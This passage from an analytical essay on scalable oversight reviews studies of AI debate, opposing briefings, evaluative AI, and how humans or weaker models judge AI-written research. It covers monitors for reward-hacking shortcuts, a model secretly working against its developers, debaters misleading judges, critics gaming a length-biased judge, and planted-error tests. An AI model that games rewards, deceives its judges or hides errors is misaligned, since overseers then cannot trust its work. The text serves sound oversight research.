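Among people who explored the evidence without a recommendation, the shift was only 0.09 and not significant (p = .137). Benk and Miller conclude that this design keeps people's own standard intact. Their data don't quite establish that, because the 95% interval (about −0.21 to 0.03) includes a shift as large as the one from a plain recommendation. An unchanged standard could also mean that people ignored the AI, although this group spent longer on each puzzle than those given a plain recommendation (48.5 seconds compared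 with 28.9).

The finding is a reason to be careful about telling the lead in an opposing briefing which answer each model gave before it was assigned a side, because that answer is also a recommendation.

### Can people do better once the help is gone?

Accuracy with help is a poor measure of independence because people can be accurate just by copying the adviser. Once the adviser is gone, any improvement has to come from the person's own ability.

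In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) measured this directly. Their 628 participants chose the best of seven exercises for fictional people. They did five cases alone, then 14 with AI help (the control group had none), then five more alone. The AI was a simulated model with 71.4% accuracy, and GPT-4 wrote its explanations.

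A *contrastive explanation* gives reasons why one answer is better than another that the person probably has in mind. In one case, Natalie, a retired 62-year-old, wanted to build muscle and become more flexible. The AI told people that many would choose resistance training for her. It then recommended Pilates because resistance training might build more muscle, but Pilates would do more for her flexibility. Buçinca and colleagues predicted the likely mistake using a second model, which they had trained on choices that other people made without help.

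Accuracy on the final five cases, adjusted for how well people did on the first five, was 47% with these explanations, 39% with ordinary explanations that only supported the AI's choice, and 32% with no AI at any stage. The two kinds of explanation differed significantly (p = 0.02), and the contrastive kind did not reduce accuracy while people had AI help. When the AI compared its choice with a random alternative instead of a likely mistake, later accuracy was 41%, only marginally different from 47%.

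Buçinca and colleagues' result is better evidence of independence than any result from the debate experiments. The closest of those was Carro and colleagues' test on related claims, which was inconclusive. But Buçinca and colleagues tested people right after the training, so the skill may not last. The right answers also came from a model of one expert's choices, so people learned to choose more like that expert.

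In the explanations that taught people most, the AI recommended an answer and argued against a specific alternative, much as an advocate would. An attacker in a briefing could similarly address the lead's written first opinion. The lead might then get better at judging later methods, which matters more if there will be many of them.

### Letting the experts settle it first

Another alternative to advocates is to have the models work out their disagreement before anyone judges it. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, tested this on 620 difficult questions, mostly in science, where two models had given different answers and one was right. The pairs were GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking. In each round, both models identified the *crux*, the premise or step on which their disagreement depended, and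 then each kept its answer or adopted the other's. They stopped when they agreed, or after five rounds. In the debate condition, neither could change its answer.

The judges were two weaker AI models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, and no humans took part. On average, they were right 62.1% of the time after the two models they were judging had tried to resolve their disagreement, 57.0% after reading two separate cases with no exchange, and 49.2% after a debate. Most of the advantage over debate came from the pair GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking, where accuracy was 67.6% compared with 46.3%. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, judges were most accurate after reading separate cases (59.3%), compared with 56.5% after an attempt to resolve the disagreement and 52.2% after a debate.

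But the judges rarely had to choose between competing answers, because the models reached agreement on about 98% of the questions. The judges adopted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases. The 62.1% therefore mostly measures how often the two models reached the right answer through discussion. On the same questions, the better model in each pair was right 64.6% of the time by itself, so a judge who knew which model was better and adopted its solo answers would have done slightly better.

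Most of the judges' errors happened because both models had settled on the same wrong answer, which Jiang and colleagues call an "agreement trap". A human who read only the outcome would see two experts agreeing and have little reason to look further. In a test with stronger judges, debate instead did about three points better, perhaps because those judges could use the conflict. The research lead may be closer to a strong judge on some questions and a weak one on others.

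The crux would be useful to the lead even without a consensus, because it shows which evidence to check first.

### Who looks for the flaw?

None of these formats leaves the whole judgment to the person, and each hands over a different part.

| Format | Who sets the possible answers | Who selects the evidence | Who weighs it | Who has to look for the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposing briefing | Whoever writes the question | Each explainer, for its own side | The person, after hearing both sides | The opposing explainer |
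| Evaluative AI | The person, perhaps from a shortlist | One system | The person | Only the person |
| Contrastive explanation | The AI compares its choice with a likely mistake | One system | The system, then the person | Only the person |
| Disagreement resolution | The two models | The two models | The models, until they agree | Each model, until it changes its answer |

Evaluative AI leaves the most judgment to the person, who chooses what to consider and how much each fact should count. An opposing briefing leaves less, but it assigns one explainer to look for flaws in the other's case. Removing the advocates removes both the incentive to mislead the lead and the assignment to look for flaws.

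In the experiment by Le and colleagues, all the evidence displayed for the expensive house pointed the wrong way, and no part of the system had the task of questioning it. An advocate for the high price would have had to look for a reason to support it, though it might not have found one in the same six features. Similarly, a system that lists evidence about the training method will include copied test questions only if it has compared the training data with the test.

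Yin, Miller and colleagues (2026) would bring back some of the conflict. In *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI*, they propose building evaluative AI on computational argumentation, a formal way of representing how arguments support or attack one another, and having several models with different sources and styles of reasoning examine the hypotheses together. It is a position paper and reports no experiment. The lead could try a simpler version by asking one model for the evidence on each hypothesis and a second for what the first left out, with neither giving a verdict.

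## Could opposing briefings govern decisions about research done by AI?

Most experiments so far gave judges questions that someone else could already answer, but research done by an AI system comes without known answers. "It works" and "it doesn't work" may both be wrong, and the evidence may be too long for anyone to read. The company that built the AI researcher may also have built the models that argue for and against its work. Two 2026 studies show how people judge such research now, and neither used a debate.

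### Who judged the work?

In the study by Chen and colleagues, programs made most of the decisions. An automated evaluator ran the safety tests on each trained model and disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions. Claude Opus 4.8, which also did the research, inspected each method's code for forbidden shortcuts before training. After training, it reviewed the runs that a monitor had flagged for possible cheating. The researchers chose faults that had public benchmarks so that success would not depend on open-ended human judgment.

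Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 choose training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a task close to the one the research lead has to approve. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version scored 65% on a Petri audit of the ten faults, compared with 72% for the released model. They warn that the result does not apply to alignment overall, and the lead cannot use the score to judge faults outside those ten.

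*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* relied on human judges. Agents running on Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 of model use to answer each of two research questions. The researchers who wrote the original papers judged the new ones, knowing that an AI had written them, and scored them 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. A second run on one question with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways.

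One agent had to find a way to detect when new data no longer resembles a model's training data. It tried a few signals from the model's internal workings, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal would. The reviewer called this "a huge leap". A briefing limited to whether such signals exist would have missed the right verdict, that the experiments did not settle the question.

The agents also received AI-written reviews, which identified many of the faults the human experts later found. But the reviews mixed fatal faults with minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach. An attacker in a briefing could similarly hide its best objection among minor ones, so the lead should ask which single objection would be enough to reject the work.

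Expert review does not reliably show which decision is correct either. When the NeurIPS conference sent the same papers to two committees, the committees disagreed on whether to accept about a quarter of them.

### How long would people need?

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model. According to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the manuscripts came from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems and form 372 groups of related results.

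Sessions in Rahman and colleagues' COVID-19 experiment took about 11 minutes each. At that rate, a person working eight hours a day without a break could give about 43 verdicts a day and would need 17 days to judge each of the 722 manuscripts once. But the judges were right only 70% of the time after a debate, and at that accuracy about 216 of the 722 verdicts would be wrong. Each manuscript also makes more than one claim, and holding ten debates per manuscript would take 168 days.

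Eleven minutes is far too little time to review a research paper. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* estimates that an ordinary conference review takes a few hours and in-depth grading takes days. The table uses four hours for a review and three days for in-depth grading.

| Human time per manuscript | Time for all 722 | In working years of 220 days |
|---|---|---|
| 11 minutes (one debate session) | 17 days | 0.08 |
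| 4 hours (ordinary review) | 361 days | 1.6 |
| 3 days (in-depth grading) | 2,166 days | 9.8 |

The model used computing power equal to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro for the average result, so a person needs about as long to do an ordinary review as the model needed to produce the result. But many copies of a model can work at once, and few people can referee a paper on operator algebras.

OpenAI supplied many of the proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each logical step, which reduces the work of reviewing them. Mathematicians still have to assess a result's assumptions and significance, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI published about half of the results without full verification. Reviewing half of the manuscripts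 at four hours each would take about 180 eight-hour days.

Explainers could also help with papers that people cannot follow. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician reports that a senior colleague found one manuscript so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it out. But a judge who reads only an explainer's clearer account is judging that account, which may leave out a flawed step in the paper.

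### Papers that fail together

Within a day of the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a single sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two used, so favourable verdicts on all three would not have been three independent pieces of evidence.

Decisions about AI safety often combine many papers. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of ten papers written by an AI, each with evidence that the next model is not secretly working against its developers. Suppose each paper's result is twice as likely if this claim is true as if it is false. If the papers are independent, a reader who starts out 50% confident in the claim should end up $2^{10}/(2^{10}+1)\approx 99.9\%$ confident. If all ten repeat the same evidence under the same assumption, they count as one paper, and the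 reader should end up 67% confident.

Irving and colleagues acknowledged in 2018 that many judgments combine several lines of evidence, while a debate follows only one. Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing debate methods still have no good way to recombine verdicts whose errors are related. The lead could get ten sound verdicts from ten briefings and still reach the wrong conclusion. One remedy is an eleventh briefing on what the ten papers have in common.

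### How little can a person inspect?

Theorists have studied how much of a debate a judge has to read. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines *debate query complexity* as the smallest number of bits (zeros and ones) a judge must inspect to reach the right verdict, whatever the dishonest side argues.

As in doubly-efficient debate, one debater writes out every step of a computation and the other names a step that it claims is wrong. The judge reads the number of that step, then compares its result with its two inputs. For a computation $f$ with $s$ steps,

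$$DQC(f)\le \log_2 s+3$$

For a million steps, the judge reads about 23 bits, 20 to find the step and three to check it. The total rises to about 33 bits for a billion steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the total grows logarithmically in this way for every problem that debate can decide efficiently.

The result does not mean that the lead can settle a research question with 23 quick looks. An expert judgment involves much more than reading one bit, and checking one step of a research argument may take an afternoon. The theorem also assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that everyone knows the computation in advance. Both assumptions fail for a long argument with a flaw that neither debater can find. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list as an open question whether debates between real language models need so few queries.

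Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, get closer to the lead's problem, with an AI agent that has written a social science paper. Its defender, Alice, says that a statistical assumption is justified because two-thirds of the published papers on the subject support it. Everyone has agreed that a majority would be enough. If Alice's conclusion is false, at most half of the papers really support it, so she is wrong about at least a sixth of them. Her opponent, Bob, picks at random from the two-thirds that she listed and finds a false one with probability

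$$\frac{1/6}{2/3}=\frac14$$

Eleven such checks would expose her with about 96% probability. If Alice instead claims 50 papers out of 99, one mistake would overturn her conclusion, and Bob might have to check all 50. The protocol lets Bob win just by showing that her case is this fragile.

Each paper may need its own argument, so the debate can continue through several levels until a person judges one small claim. If there are $d$ levels and each has a one-in-four chance of success, one run exposes a false conclusion with probability $4^{-d}$. For three levels, that probability is 1 in 64, so it takes about 191 runs to have a 95% chance of exposing the false conclusion. Checking every branch, with 99 papers at each level, would take about 970,000 runs. At 11 minutes per judgment, 191 runs would still take one person more than four working days to settle a single claim.

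Bob needs fewer runs if he already knows where the flaw is. But Li and colleagues prove that when he has to search for it, no protocol that treats human judgments as answers from a black box can do fundamentally better. The work is theoretical, with no human or AI judges.

### What a safety case asks of the judge

Buhl and colleagues put debate into a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Their AI researcher works for perhaps 12 hours in a data centre with no outside connection and sends back something like a research paper. The safety case needs four claims:

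1. Training has taught the system to play the debate game well.
2. A system that plays it well is mostly honest.
3. Continued training keeps the system honest while it is in use.
4. The few remaining errors cannot cause unacceptable harm.

The second claim depends on the judges. People would be too slow to judge every debate in training, so an AI model would simulate their verdicts. Buhl and colleagues therefore assume that people make only limited systematic errors, and that the simulated verdicts differ only slightly from real ones. They suggest trial debates on questions with known answers, such as mathematics problems, but warn that good results there may not carry over to questions nobody can check. They also say nobody knows how small the systematic error must be.

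Random mistakes matter less because the company would debate each finished paper several times and use it only if it passed every time. Suppose a false paper has a 10% chance of passing one debate. Its chance of passing three independent debates is then 0.1%. But if 5% of false papers contain a flaw that fools the judge every time, at least 5% will pass however often the company repeats the debate.

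Buhl and colleagues do not think anyone can yet make a strong argument of this kind. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) objects instead that AI safety researchers often use safety cases to justify a finished system, whereas safety-critical industries use them to reduce hazards throughout a system's life. By the same reasoning, the lead should order the first briefing on the research plan, while the briefing can still change the experiment.

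### When a weaker AI model is the judge

If people cannot judge everything, AI models will have to do some of the judging. Carro and colleagues found mixed results when weaker models judged debates, but two other 2026 studies help explain when a critic is useful.

Kenton and colleagues trained a single model both to write and to attack solutions to competition-style mathematics problems. The judge could solve only 67% of the problems itself. It voted eight times on each solution, and the average vote was the reward.

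The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with a critic and 72.6% without one. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. The two-point gain is modest, but without a critic, accuracy fell after its peak, and a company with no answer key could not have known when to stop training.

In early trials with no word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but Kenton and colleagues note that such limits also stop a critic from explaining a complicated objection.

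Elasky and colleagues did no training and measured how well judges sorted right solutions from wrong ones. Their measure, macro-F1, starts with a score for each kind of solution:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

For wrong solutions, $P$ is the share of the judge's rejections that are justified, and $R$ is the share of wrong solutions that the judge rejects. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for wrong and right solutions, so a judge who approves everything scores badly.

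| Debater | Judge | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Change in macro-F1 with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 points (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 points (not significant) |

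The top row's gain shrank to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. The first and fourth pairs have almost the same gap in solving ability, yet the critic helped only the first. Elasky and colleagues therefore suggest two other tests before relying on an AI judge: whether the critic recognises wrong solutions better than the judge does, and whether the judge checks the critic's objections. Five pairs are too few to confirm that these tests predict when a critic helps.

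Both studies used problems whose answers a program could check. To run the same test on research claims, a company would need examples that people had already judged correctly.

### Which decisions get a full debate?

No study has tested a complete system that uses opposing briefings to govern research done by AI. The division below is a proposal, and its last column gives the evidence for each part.

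| Decision | Who gives the verdict | What researchers have tested |
|---|---|---|
| Does the code reproduce the reported score? Does a formal proof hold? | A program | Already in use for benchmark scores and for many of OpenAI's proofs |
| Which of 1,601 methods deserve another test? | An AI judge with a critic; people judge a random sample again | AI judges on mathematics, programming and visual puzzles, but not on open-ended research |
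| Should this method go into the next model? | The lead, after a full opposing briefing | Human judges on stories and factual claims, but not on research decisions |

A decision should move down the table when a single mistake would have serious consequences or be hard to undo. It should also go to a person when the AI judge and the critic disagree, or when the evidence comes from one developer's models at every stage, since those models may miss the same errors.

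Sampling suits the middle row because it measures how often the AI judge is wrong. Suppose people choose 60 of the 722 manuscripts at random, spend four hours on each, or 30 working days in total, and find no faults. The share of faulty manuscripts could still be almost 5%, or about 35 manuscripts. If only one manuscript is faulty, the sample has an 8% chance of including it. Sampling can therefore support a decision to keep using an AI judge, but not a decision that depends on one particular paper.

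People would then spend less time giving verdicts and more time deciding what counts as good evidence, writing the questions and investigating disagreements. They would also have to supply test cases with known answers to check whether any judge, human or AI, can be trusted.

### Planted errors

The sampling calculation assumes that people notice every fault they see. A company could test its judges, as it would test an explainer, by mixing papers with planted errors into the ordinary work. Both explainers would receive the altered version, and the judge would not know which papers were tests. Unaltered papers with known answers would show how often judges reject good work.

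Let $c$ be the share of planted errors that judges catch, $a$ the share of sound papers that they wrongly reject, and $f$ the share of real papers that they reject. If judges perform equally well on real papers, the true share of faulty papers is

$$r=\frac{f-a}{c-a}$$

Suppose judges catch 40 of 50 planted errors (80%) and wrongly reject 10% of sound papers in a test, then reject 20% of real papers. If the test rates also hold for real papers, about 14% of the real papers are faulty, as are about 3.6% of those the judges accept. But catching 40 of 50 is compatible with a true catch rate from about 66% to 90%. At 66%, about 7.6% of accepted papers would be faulty, and at 90%, about 1.6% would be.

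Bowkis and colleagues argue that real errors may be harder to catch than planted ones because training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves those they miss. AI systems may also make mistakes that no person would think of planting. Bowkis and colleagues propose having one team prompt an AI agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers while another team, with AI help, tries to find them. No published study appears to have tested human judges of opposing briefings in this way.

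OpenAI's manuscripts are a source of natural errors. The company withdrew three and, within a day, revised 14 others. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI promised to keep earlier versions public. Researchers could give judges the original versions and see who finds the errors, as long as the judges and explainers could not look up the corrections.

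The most useful test would compare judges who read a paper with an opposing briefing against judges who spend the same time on the paper alone. If briefings raised the share of faulty papers that judges caught from 50% to 65%, a reliable test would need about 170 faulty papers in each group. At four hours per paper, the two groups together would take 170 working days. Including an equal number of sound papers would bring the total to 340 days, almost as long as reviewing all 722 manuscripts once.
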